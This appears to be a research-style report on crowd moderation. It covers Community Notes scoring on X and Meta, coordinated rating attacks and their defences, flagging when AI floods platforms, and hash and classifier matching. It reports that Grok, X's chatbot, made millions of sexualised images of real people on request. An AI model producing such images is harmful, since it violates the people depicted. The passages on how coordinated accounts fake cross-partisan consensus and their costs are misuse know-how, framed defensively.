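The penalty on note scores also makes X wait. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that offer no support. If k people have rated a note, and r is their average support after subtracting the global mean, their leniency and the effect of leaning, then:

note score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

To reach 0.40, a note needs 9 ratings at r = 0.8, 18 at r = 0.6, and 36 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.4 or below, no number of ratings is enough. If a note has no leaning, a "helpful" from an average rater is worth 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66, so an average of 0.8 is possible only if the raters are stricter than usual.

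Under this formula, a mildly positive rating can make a note fail. The note with seven supporters on each side scores 0.402. If a fifteenth rater with average leniency and no leaning rates it "somewhat helpful", the score falls to 0.392, below the threshold, because that rating counts as only 0.16 and pulls the average down.

Waiting for more ratings makes sense in principle, because a handful may be unrepresentative and is easy to fake, but many notes never receive them. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them had enough average support to pass eventually if later ratings resembled the earlier ones. Among those old enough to follow up, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

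Most notes are never published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al.) cites research showing that X published 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. In Laprevotte's data, the share was about 11% from November 2025 to August 2026, after X added a second scoring model that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

Estimates of the average delay vary widely, but even the shortest is too long for a false story that spreads in an afternoon. In *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, Jahangir (2026) gives 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Truong and colleagues cite 26 hours. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, cites another study's average of 65.7 hours after the original post in *Assessing Meta's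 Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026).

The delay matters because notes appear to work once people see them. Studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that 93.1% of the false election claims it checked on X had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). A note can be missing because nobody wrote one or because the two sides did not agree on it, and a faster scoring rule would help only in the second case.

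Meta's system publishes even less. It showed about 900 notes in its first six months, roughly 6% of those proposed. European fact-checkers contrast this with the 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union that Meta labelled with fact-checking warnings over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one fact-check can label many posts, but the gap is still very large.

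Low publication rates may also drive volunteers away. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Truong and colleagues write that people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

### How one side can block a note

Bridging prevents one side from publishing a note by itself, but makes it easy for one side to block one. Suppose 20 raters on each side have called a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.54. If 13 more people from one side call it unhelpful, the score drops below 0.39, the level at which X may take down a published note. The note would still have 40 supporters and 13 opponents, with supporters in the majority on both sides.

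Someone seems to have exploited this in Britain. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a coordinated effort that appears to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. It is unclear who ran the effort. Indicator believes it may be the first documented case of organised political manipulation of the system.

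Organisers can also recruit real users in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The author of the false post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. The note lost that status about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that Telegram channel and another. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but notes also lose their status without a campaign, as more people rate them.

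Simulations confirm that blocking notes is easier than publishing them. In a test on 10,000 published notes, Laprevotte found that a single hostile rating from an established account could take down 24.4% of them. A single supportive rating could publish only 0.2% of a similar sample of pending notes. A likely reason is that notes appear as soon as their scores reach the publication threshold, so many remain close to it. The median score of X's published notes was only 0.416 in Laprevotte's version of the model. That version leaves out several of X's safeguards, so the real figure for a single account is probably lower.

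Truong and colleagues studied what happens when some raters are hostile. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true score, and ran X's published code on the resulting ratings. Because they set the true scores themselves, they could count every mistake the code made, which nobody can do with real notes.

The code made many mistakes even when all the raters were honest. With a realistic pattern of ratings, it typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, compared with only 1.3% when 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of the difference, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

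The researchers then added raters who called good notes unhelpful. Once about 12% of all raters did this consistently, no helpful notes appeared. X tries to catch such raters by removing those who often disagree with the outcome. This worked while there were few of them, but at about 12% they began to determine the outcomes themselves, so their ratings no longer looked wrong.

Hostile raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them. Where raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could block nine in ten targeted notes. Notes from the other side were unaffected. X could look for this pattern, since the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%. But the model also became worse at identifying which side a note came from.

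X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. But the simulation spread its hostile raters across all the notes, while a real group could concentrate on a few and would need far fewer accounts to block them. The percentages are therefore a better guide to what a large faction of volunteers could do to the whole system than to how many accounts it would take to block one note. The simulation also tested only X's core algorithm and its filter on raters, not its full set of safeguards.

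### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Publishing a bad note should be harder than blocking a good one, because publication requires support from both sides. But X infers a rater's leaning entirely from past ratings. Coordinated accounts can therefore build rating histories that make them look like each other's opponents, and their later agreement on a note will look like consensus between the sides.

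Selvam and colleagues tested this in a simulation on a copy of X's public data. They had 100 accounts rate 100 notes each, and X's model then gave the accounts leanings from −0.4 to 0.4. They also calculated how many coordinated ratings it would take to lift real notes above the 0.40 threshold. Among notes that scored below the median and had at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten additional coordinated ratings.

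The 10.7% figure applies if the attacker has accounts with leanings anywhere between −1 and 1. It falls to 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. The attacker could not get any note that X would have classed as unhelpful (a score below −0.05) published with fewer than ten ratings. The attack therefore mainly helps publish mediocre notes or notes on which opinion is unsettled, not notes that most people have rejected. These could include a false note if its first raters were careless.

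The researchers estimate that such an attack costs about $30.50 a note. That covers one month of phone service for ten accounts at $3 each, plus ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate seems too low for a first attack, since X requires accounts to be at least six months old, and paying for ten phone lines for six months would cost $180. Giving all ten accounts a history of 100 ratings each would cost another $50 at five cents a rating, unless the attacker automated the work. But the attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes, which would lower the cost per note.

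The study also found a flaw in how the model fits its line. If a note's supporters all have similar leanings, one "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side can raise its score. Suppose 20 average raters with a leaning of −0.5 rate a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.24. If a rater at −1 then rates it not helpful, the line tilts and the score rises to 0.28. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.25. The note would still be below the threshold, but a "not helpful" rating shouldn't raise a note's score.

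Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X's system, and a fifth was an intern on the team. They had little reason to exaggerate their own product's weakness, which makes the attack results more believable, but their account of how well X's defences work deserves more caution.

### X's other defences

X looks for accounts whose ratings match each other unusually often. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see whether it changes much. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to countering their attack, because accounts that repeatedly support the same targets become easier to spot. It is less likely to catch a group that uses its accounts only once. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which also works mainly against accounts that an attacker uses heavily.

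The rule that a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side is a good defence against an ordinary brigade, whose members share a leaning. It does little against accounts built to look like opponents of each other, because they supply ratings from both sides. The researchers expect the rule to add only a few ratings to the number such an attack needs.

In response to the study, X added a check that takes away the attacker's choice of what to rate. X now calculates a second score using only ratings it asked people for, leaving out those from people who came across the note or went looking for it. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note doesn't appear.

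Suppose X asks a random 1% of raters about each note. An attacker who needs ten accounts in that sample must control about 1,000, since on average only one in 100 will be asked. In the researchers' cost model, this raises the attacker's cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. The check excludes nobody, and honest volunteers can still rate whatever they like. But $3,000 would not deter a government or a well-funded campaign, and the estimate comes from the model, not from attacks on the live system.

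The check also needs enough ratings from people X picks at random and asks to rate notes. In one group of 11,498 notes that Laprevotte examined, only 635 had at least three such ratings. In another group of about the same size, 3,368 did. A score based on two or three people can differ from the main score by chance, so a strict check would hold back many good notes and a lenient one would miss some attacks.

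The new check stops notes from appearing, but it doesn't bring back notes that a hostile group has pushed below the threshold. The British operation and the Telegram appeals were attacks of that kind.

Publishing a note can also help X's defences, because more people see the note, some of them rate it, and a poor one may lose its status. The attacker would then have to keep adding ratings. Selvam and colleagues didn't model this, so keeping a bad note up may take more effort than they estimate. The public would still see the note in the meantime, possibly while the post was spreading fastest.

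### Publishing by precedent

Most ways of making Community Notes safer also make it slower. A higher threshold for publishing notes, or a larger minimum number of ratings, would make attacks harder but would also hold back good notes. Laprevotte looked for a better compromise by comparing each new note with notes that X had already published.

The rule describes a note with eight numbers. For each side, it records the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people with strong leanings. It adjusts for leniency and caps the weight of any single rating. One note has a better record than another if it does at least as well on all eight numbers, meaning no less support, no fewer ratings and no more opposition on either side.

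A note appears if it meets four conditions:

- It has a better record than at least five notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rated unhelpful has a better record than it does.
- Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet the other conditions if someone added one hostile rating of the maximum weight to either side.

The last condition guarantees mathematically that a single extra rating cannot undo the case for publishing the note. An additional supportive rating can't count against the note either, so the problem with "somewhat helpful" ratings disappears. But the guarantee doesn't cover two or more hostile accounts, raters who change their earlier ratings, or changes to the list of earlier notes. It also assumes that the raters' leanings stay fixed, whereas a live system would have to update them from time to time, which would give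 coordinated accounts another chance to pose as opponents.

Laprevotte tested the rule offline by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, plus 35,945 that X did not. For notes published by both, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean was higher because X took a very long time to publish some notes. The median gain is small compared with average delays of 15 hours or more, so the rule's main benefit is the additional notes.

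Ratings from randomly sampled users suggest these notes were reasonably good. Of the ratings that called a note either helpful or unhelpful, 85.8% were favourable for notes that only the new rule published, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes that both published. Lowering X's bar to 0.31 would have added about as many notes, but with a favourable share of 83.8%. These ratings are a better test than those that decided publication, because the raters didn't choose the notes. However, they still measure whether people liked a note, not whether it was true.

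About a third of the additional notes published before their status locked no longer met the conditions when it locked. Rechecking the notes until then would leave 22,351 additional notes, with a favourable share of 91.0%, but the public would already have seen the notes that were dropped.

The rule also changes which attacks are easiest. Laprevotte simulated attacks on X's core model alone, on a system that publishes a note if either the core model or the new rule accepts it, and on a safer version of the combined system. The safer version publishes a note under the new rule only if it would still qualify after losing its strongest supportive rating. The table gives the share of targeted notes that established accounts could take down or get published:

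| Attack | Core model alone | With the new rule | With the safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account takes a note down | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 5 accounts take a note down | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| 5 accounts get a note published | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| 20 accounts get a note published | 66.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |

The new rule is a strong defence against one hostile account but only a modest one against five. It also makes publishing a note more than four times as easy for five accounts. The simulation gave the attacker's accounts more weight under the new rule than under the core model, so it may overstate this problem. The new rule ignores accounts created after the leanings were last updated, which keeps out new fake accounts but also honest newcomers.

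The safer version adds 19,927 notes instead of 35,945, and its median lead over X shrinks to about ten minutes. An attacker with 20 established accounts succeeds about two thirds of the time under any of the three systems, so a platform would still need to check for coordinated accounts and request ratings itself.

Publishing more notes and rechecking them until they lock seems reasonable if the greater danger is that false posts go uncorrected. But during an election that a well-organised group is trying to influence, a false note that appears to have support from both sides could do more damage than a missing one, because readers have been told to trust that kind of agreement.

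### Where Meta should hold back

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expands its notes system beyond the United States. In March 2026 the Board advised leaving out countries with a history of large, deliberate disinformation networks until tests, including simulated attacks, show that Meta's safeguards are good enough. The Board expects the danger to grow as AI makes it easier to create and run large numbers of accounts.

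This precaution is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Meta gave the Board only general figures, in confidence, so the Board relied largely on research about X. That research included a simulation of X's core algorithm, in which Truong and colleagues found that 5% to 20% of raters could block targeted notes. Meta said it had detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes and considered its safeguards sufficient. The Board replied that nobody could verify this without more data.

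In its opinion, the Board doubted the system's speed and resistance to manipulation, but neither endorsed nor opposed expansion to more countries as a whole. Laprevotte cites the opinion as the source for writing that Meta itself found the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand, which the opinion doesn't support. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it would implement the Board's advice "in part" and was still considering expansion.

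The Board also warned that this scoring can go wrong without an attack. X's model places everyone on the one scale that best explains how people rate notes. An expert told the Board that in some countries this scale might separate a football star's fans from his critics instead of separating political opponents. The model would then treat agreement between those two groups as consensus across the country's political divisions.

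A single scale can be dangerous even when it captures a real political division. Two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and a hostile note about that minority could then win support from both. Adding scales might help, and experts told the Board that this is technically possible. But Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more scales may treat differences in humour or writing style as differences of opinion. The Board recommended extreme caution in countries where conflict involves more than one division, and advised Meta to begin in places similar to those where it already has data.

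## When harmful content grows faster than flags

Many Community Notes on X never appear because too few people rate them. Flagging also depends on users' attention. Generative AI can multiply the harmful items on a platform without adding users to notice them, so a flagging system can fail even when nobody submits false flags.

### The same flags on more items

Suppose a platform hides an item once it has three flags, and its users send 3,000 flags a month about 1,000 harmful items. If the flags fall at random, the chance that an item gets at least three is:

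1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

Here λ is the average number of flags per item. At an average of 3, the platform hides 58% of the harmful items. The table shows what happens if the number of items grows while users still send 3,000 flags:

| Harmful items | Average flags per item | Share hidden | Number hidden | Number left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 58% | 577 | 423 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 382 | 1,618 |
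| 5,000 | 0.6 | 2.3% | 116 | 4,884 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.36% | 36 | 9,964 |

With ten times the content, the platform hides about a sixteenth as many items as before, because three flags have to land on the same item. When flags are sparse, the chance of this is roughly λ³/6, where λ is the average number of flags per item. If the number of items doubles and the number of flags stays the same, λ halves and each item's chance of being hidden falls to about an eighth, so the total number hidden falls to about a quarter.

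A threshold of one flag would avoid this collapse. The platform would hide 950 of the 1,000 items and 2,592 of the 10,000, but a single user could then hide any item.

Sending every flagged item to a reviewer instead, as YouTube does, moves the problem to review capacity. The same 3,000 flags now cover 2,592 different items instead of 950, so reviewers have 2.7 times as much to check. Even a small increase in flagged items can create a growing backlog. A team that can check 1,000 items a day keeps up with 950 new ones, but if 1,100 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 100 items daily. After a month, a new item waits three days, and the wait keeps getting longer.

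### When a few items get most of the views

The table assumes that attention is evenly spread and that the total number of flags stays fixed. If each new item had as many viewers as the old ones, and those viewers flagged at the same rate, the average would stay at 3 flags per item. The average falls when the number of harmful items grows faster than the number of views they receive. This is likely, because people have limited time to spend online.

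Attention is also very uneven on most platforms. Suppose a tenth of the harmful items get 90% of the views, and therefore 90% of the flags. With 1,000 items, the 100 popular ones average 27 flags each, and the platform hides almost all of them and about four others. With 10,000 items, the 1,000 popular ones average 2.7 flags each, and the platform hides about 506.

The number hidden therefore rises almost fivefold, because on the smaller platform most flags went to items that already had enough to be hidden. But coverage still gets worse, with the hidden items accounting for about 90% of harmful views in the first case and 46% in the second. The 9,000 items with small audiences get hardly any flags. That may be tolerable for spam, but not for a threat or a faked nude of a classmate, which can do harm even if only a handful of people see it.

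### How much has been produced, and how much people see

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of producing abuse. The decline also slows as a capability ages, to about 4.7-fold a year after two years, and models have long been able to write passable insults. Even at the slower rate, a fixed budget would buy 4.7 times as many items after a year. In the first example, that increase would cut the number hidden from 577 to about 127.

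Music streaming provides an unusually clear record of how fast AI-generated content is growing. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 34% of its uploads. By mid-2026 it was receiving about 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day in October 2026, and more than half of all uploads on peak days. The first two pairs of figures imply that other uploads stayed at roughly 95,000 a day, so the AI tracks added to human music rather than replacing it.

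Listeners hear little of this music. AI tracks account for 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. AI music is not harmful in itself. Deezer also keeps it out of recommendations, which presumably lowers its share of streams. But the gap between uploads and streams shows that upload counts can greatly overstate how much reaches people.

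Some AI-generated material does reach a large audience. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* examines 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that had a total of over 30 million views, an average of about 98,000 each. Instagram accounted for 24.8% of the posts but 64.9% of the engagement. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism on social media, selected and checked these posts itself, and popular posts are easier to find, so the average is a poor guide to how many views a typical AI-generated post gets.

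The most sudden increase came from Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. This took nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

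The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, arrived at about 3 million by also counting men and children. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, or 65%, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. With a sample that large, sampling error is small. The bigger uncertainties are that an AI tool classified the images and, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, that the estimate does not separate altered photos of real people from images made from text alone. The estimate covers 11 days, which works out to about 270,000 images a day. For comparison, YouTube's users worldwide sent about 330,000 flags a day in late 2017.

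### Child sexual abuse material

Figures on child sexual abuse material have also risen steeply, but they measure different things. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, through which the public and technology companies in the United States report suspected abuse. AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC has also published a 2025 total of 1.5 million, which includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services that contained no actionable information.

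Even the smaller total doesn't count new images. More than 200,000 of the reports lack details on how AI was involved, and 12,000 concern material that companies found in training data. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and another 30,000 concern attempts to make it by uploading a file with a text prompt. The 400,000 are also only about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025 (NCMEC, *The Work Never Stops*, 2026).

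The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material. It judged 6,310 AI-generated images illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The number of AI videos had already risen from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026).

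Growth was slower over the whole of 2025, when images and videos together rose 14% to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos grew by more than 3,400, so still images must have fallen, by about a third if the categories match, and part of the increase in 2026 is a recovery. AI material remains a relatively small proportion of the reports IWF handles, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). The figures include only material that analysts found and had time to assess, so the actual amount could be much larger.

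### What software finds and what it leaves to users

Detection software can examine every upload, so unlike flagging, it scales with the amount of content. YouTube reported that software was first to detect about 80% of the 8.3 million videos the company removed in the last three months of 2017. This figure is old and covers only one company, so it may not reflect the current split between software and users.

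A high share of removals by software is also ambiguous. Suppose software catches 900 of 1,000 harmful items, and users' flags remove 50 of the 100 it misses, so software accounts for about 95% of removals. If harmful content grows tenfold, software still catches 90%, and flags still remove 50 items, software's share rises to more than 99%, but the number of harmful items left up rises from 50 to 950. A platform could present the higher percentage as progress even though flags were removing a smaller share of what the software missed.

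Software probably misses some kinds of post more than others. In CyberWell's sample, platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, and those that stayed up mostly relied on coded language, mockery or labels such as "#satire". A person who knows the code can recognise such a post, so flags matter most where software is weakest. Removal rates were 88.2% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X. CyberWell attributes some of the difference to clearer rules on AI content at TikTok and Meta. Its figures don't separate removals that began with a flag from those that began with software.

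Automated detection can also overwhelm the people it is meant to help, as Amazon's 1.1 million unusable reports did at NCMEC. Companies could at least label the AI-generated material they report. NCMEC's form has had an option for this since October 2023, but between 2023 and 2025 companies marked only about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

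### Limiting how much new accounts can post

Preventing harmful posts also makes the remaining flags more useful. In the first example, a limit that cut the harmful items from 10,000 to 2,000 would raise the number hidden from 36 to 382.

An attacker can get around a posting limit by buying more accounts. If new accounts may post five times a day, 10,000 posts a day require 2,000 accounts, which cost $200 at the British price of 10 cents per phone verification. If the accounts survive for a month, each post costs less than a tenth of a cent. If the platform closes them all after a day, each post costs two cents, about 30 times as much. A posting limit therefore works best when the platform also finds fake accounts quickly, and it does little against accounts that someone has left to age. It would not have slowed Grok, because the images came from the chatbot's own account.

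Most honest newcomers would never notice a limit of five posts a day. The exceptions include witnesses posting from a flood or a protest, and people rebuilding an account they lost to mass reporting. A platform could let them post more after a phone call or a quick review, but that again takes staff time.

### Reviewing the most harmful items first

When reviewers can't check everything, the order in which they check items matters. In the example with uneven attention, a team that can check 1,000 of the 10,000 items would cover about 10% of the views if it chose at random and 90% if it chose the 1,000 most popular. But it would have to choose them before people viewed them. CyberWell found that posts glorifying or inciting violence often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of views. A platform can reduce such delays by predicting an item's audience and checking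 again when its views pass, say, 1,000 and 10,000.

A sensible way to prioritize items is to multiply the chance that each breaks a rule by its severity and by the number of people likely to see it before a decision. Expected views alone would be a poor guide. For example, if two items count as equally severe, a dubious health claim with a 20% chance of breaking a rule and 50,000 expected views scores 10,000, while a threat against a named person with a 50% chance and 40 expected views scores 20. The threat goes first only if the platform treats it as more than 500 times as severe.

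Whatever weights a platform picks, people harassed in small groups will wait longer for help unless the abuse counts as very serious. Popular creators face more reviews and therefore more chances of a mistaken removal. Ranking by severity also lets dishonest flaggers jump the queue by choosing the most serious category. Platforms can limit this by ignoring the category chosen by flaggers who often get it wrong.

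### Holding back reach

Deezer leaves AI tracks on the service but keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Listeners could hardly have identified these tracks by flagging, because 97% of people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer also pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated, which removes much of the reason to upload the tracks.

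The low share of streams is encouraging, but Wendel gives no figure for what it would have been without the restriction. Errors also hurt musicians. If the detector mislabelled one human track in 1,000, about 95 a day would stop being recommended at current volumes. Their creators might never find out why so few people were listening, although Deezer's visible labels make this less likely than a hidden penalty would.

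A social network could apply the same principle to all posts from unfamiliar accounts and show them to few people until someone has checked them. But users can't flag posts they don't see, so reviewers or software would have to do the checking. If they could check 1,000 posts a day and 10,000 new ones came in, nine in ten would still be waiting at the end of the day.

A better version shows every post to a small audience first, then releases the posts that pass. If 1% of viewers flag harmful items, the first 300 viewers produce an average of three flags per item, enough to hide 58% of the harmful items. The first 1,000 produce an average of ten, enough to hide 99.7%. The average number of flags per item then no longer falls as the number of items grows, but users have to view the harmful material. Showing 10,000 harmful items to 300 viewers each means 3 million views of unchecked material.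 Honest posts are also delayed, which matters most for news and posts about passing trends.

Once a chatbot has turned someone's photograph into a sexual image, limiting the image's reach does little for that person, particularly if people they know are among the first viewers. In such cases, the effective limit is on what the chatbot can produce. On January 9, 2026, xAI restricted Grok's editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget dismissed as turning the problem into "a premium feature". Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

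## Variants that each need a new flag

One upheld flag is normally enough for a platform to remove every copy of a harmful post. Once a reviewer has upheld a flag on a video, software can compute a short code from the file, called a fingerprint or hash, and add it to a list. It then blocks any new upload whose code matches one on the list. Child safety organisations coordinate such lists for many companies, so a flag on one site can also protect users of another.

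All of this depends on recognising near-duplicates, which are altered copies that carry the same harmful content.

### What a fingerprint can match

An exact hash practically never matches the wrong item. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) puts the chance at about 1 in 10³⁸. But the hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so saving a picture at a different size, even by accident, produces a file that no longer matches.

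A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. A resized or slightly faded copy gives almost the same 64 values, so software can treat two pictures as a match if, say, no more than five values differ. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are more elaborate systems of this kind.

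The tolerance causes false matches. Scheffler and Mayer give false match rates from 3 in 100 million for the best perceptual hash they know of to about 1 in 1,000 for others. People shared an estimated 4.5 billion images a day on WhatsApp in 2017. At that volume, the lowest rate would produce about 135 false matches a day and the highest about 4.5 million.

Newer perceptual hashes use neural networks, and an attacker who knows how they work can usually get an altered copy past them. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these hashes in the laboratory, and such attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. Their defence cut this to 11.8%, and cut the success rate of attackers without inside knowledge from 20.6% to 1.3%. The defence compares several slightly noisy versions of each pair of pictures. It also makes an invisible change to each picture before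 the platform publishes it, so that later copies are easier to recognise. The platform can't do that for a picture that first spread somewhere else.

Embeddings compare posts by meaning. A neural network turns each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts about the same thing get similar lists. "The mayor has resigned" and "Our mayor just quit" share only one word, but their embeddings should be close. The embedding of "The mayor has not resigned" will often be close to them too, even though it means the opposite.

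### When there is no original

Perceptual hashes work because every altered copy comes from one picture. If someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of the same invented riot, none is a copy of another. The crowd stands in a different place each time, so a hash of one picture is little help in recognizing the next. Sun and colleagues tested only altered copies, so their low attack rates don't show that hashes can handle redrawn scenes. Text has the same problem, since a chatbot can word one insult in 100 ways.

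Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how rewording affects detection in *TeleTwin*. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels and added fictional campaigns to the dataset, using a language model to write them and posting nothing on Telegram. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels that mixed ordinary posts with the campaign's message. They then checked how often each detection method ranked a campaign channel above a real one.

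A method that looks for identical text did this perfectly when the campaign's channels copied and pasted, but its score fell to between 36% and 53%, about as good as tossing a coin, once each channel posted its own paraphrase. Embeddings still found every campaign whose channels each posted the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each channel posted only one vague message a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The methods scored whole channels over two weeks, so matching single posts could be harder because each provides much less data.

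Rewording a false claim doesn't always make it harder to match to an existing fact-check. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested software that does this matching. They had GPT-4o edit thousands of claims the way people do online and scored how high the right fact-check then ranked, out of 100. On one set of claims, even heavy rewriting by the model lowered the score by at most about 2 points and often raised it, perhaps because a chatbot tends to restate a claim in plain, standard language. On the other set, it lowered the score by up to 9 points. Typos lowered some systems' scores by more than 15 points, and swapping all the names in a claim lowered scores by up to 19.

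These rewrites were not designed to escape detection, and a second check removed any that no longer fitted the fact-check. They are a fair test of ordinary sharing, but a determined attacker's rewrites would be harder to match. The study also found that platforms can use chatbots to rewrite claims before matching them. When the researchers had GPT-4o restate each incoming claim in a standard form, a small embedding model's score on a set of new claims rose from 52.5 to 58.0.

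### Judging each variant on its own

A classifier does not need an original, because it estimates whether each item is harmful by itself. In principle, it can catch the hundredth variant as easily as the first. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested this on 1,500 AI-generated images that people had labelled. The table gives results for two commercial tools, OpenAI's moderation system and Amazon's Rekognition:

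| Harm | OpenAI: harmful images caught | OpenAI: alarms that were right | Rekognition: harmful images caught | Rekognition: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30% | 98% | 71% | 65% |
| Violence | 69% | 93% | 63% | 94% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 93% | 65% | 18% |
| Hate | 4% | 4% | 7% | 100% |

Changing the settings would prevent some of these misses. OpenAI's tool was good at ranking self-harm images above harmless ones, so a lower cut-off would catch many more of them but also raise more false alarms. No cut-off would make it good at detecting hateful images, partly because it has no category for them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the tools perform poorly because they were trained mostly on real photographs. That is plausible, but the study didn't test the tools on comparable real photographs, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the images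 being AI-generated.

For text, the evidence that AI makes hate harder to catch is weaker than it looks. *HateBench* (2025) concluded that detectors are less effective on the output of newer language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and reached the same conclusion. They scored detectors from 0 to 1, combining the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were hateful. OpenAI's current detector scored 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.66 on text from GPT-4.

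But about 72% of the GPT-3.5 samples were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 samples, and this score rises with the share of hateful texts. A detector that labeled every text hateful would score 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 samples and 0.46 on the GPT-4 samples. OpenAI's detector beat that baseline by more on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. It scored only 0.52 on hate written by people, so AI authorship doesn't seem to be the main difficulty.

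### Pooling flags over variants

If the classifier misses a variant, users have to flag it, and each variant may get very few flags. Suppose ten variants of a post receive an average of 0.3 flags each, and the platform hides anything with three flags. If the platform counts flags for each variant separately, each has about a 0.4% chance of being hidden. If software recognises all ten as one item and adds up their flags, the total averages 3, and there is a 58% chance that it reaches the threshold and all ten are hidden.

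The benefit falls quickly if the matching is incomplete. If the software recognises only five of the ten variants, those five together receive 1.5 flags on average and have a 19% chance of being hidden. The platform then hides about 10% of the variants on average instead of 58%.

The platform should also count each flagger only once per cluster. Otherwise, one person who flags three of the variants could hide all ten.

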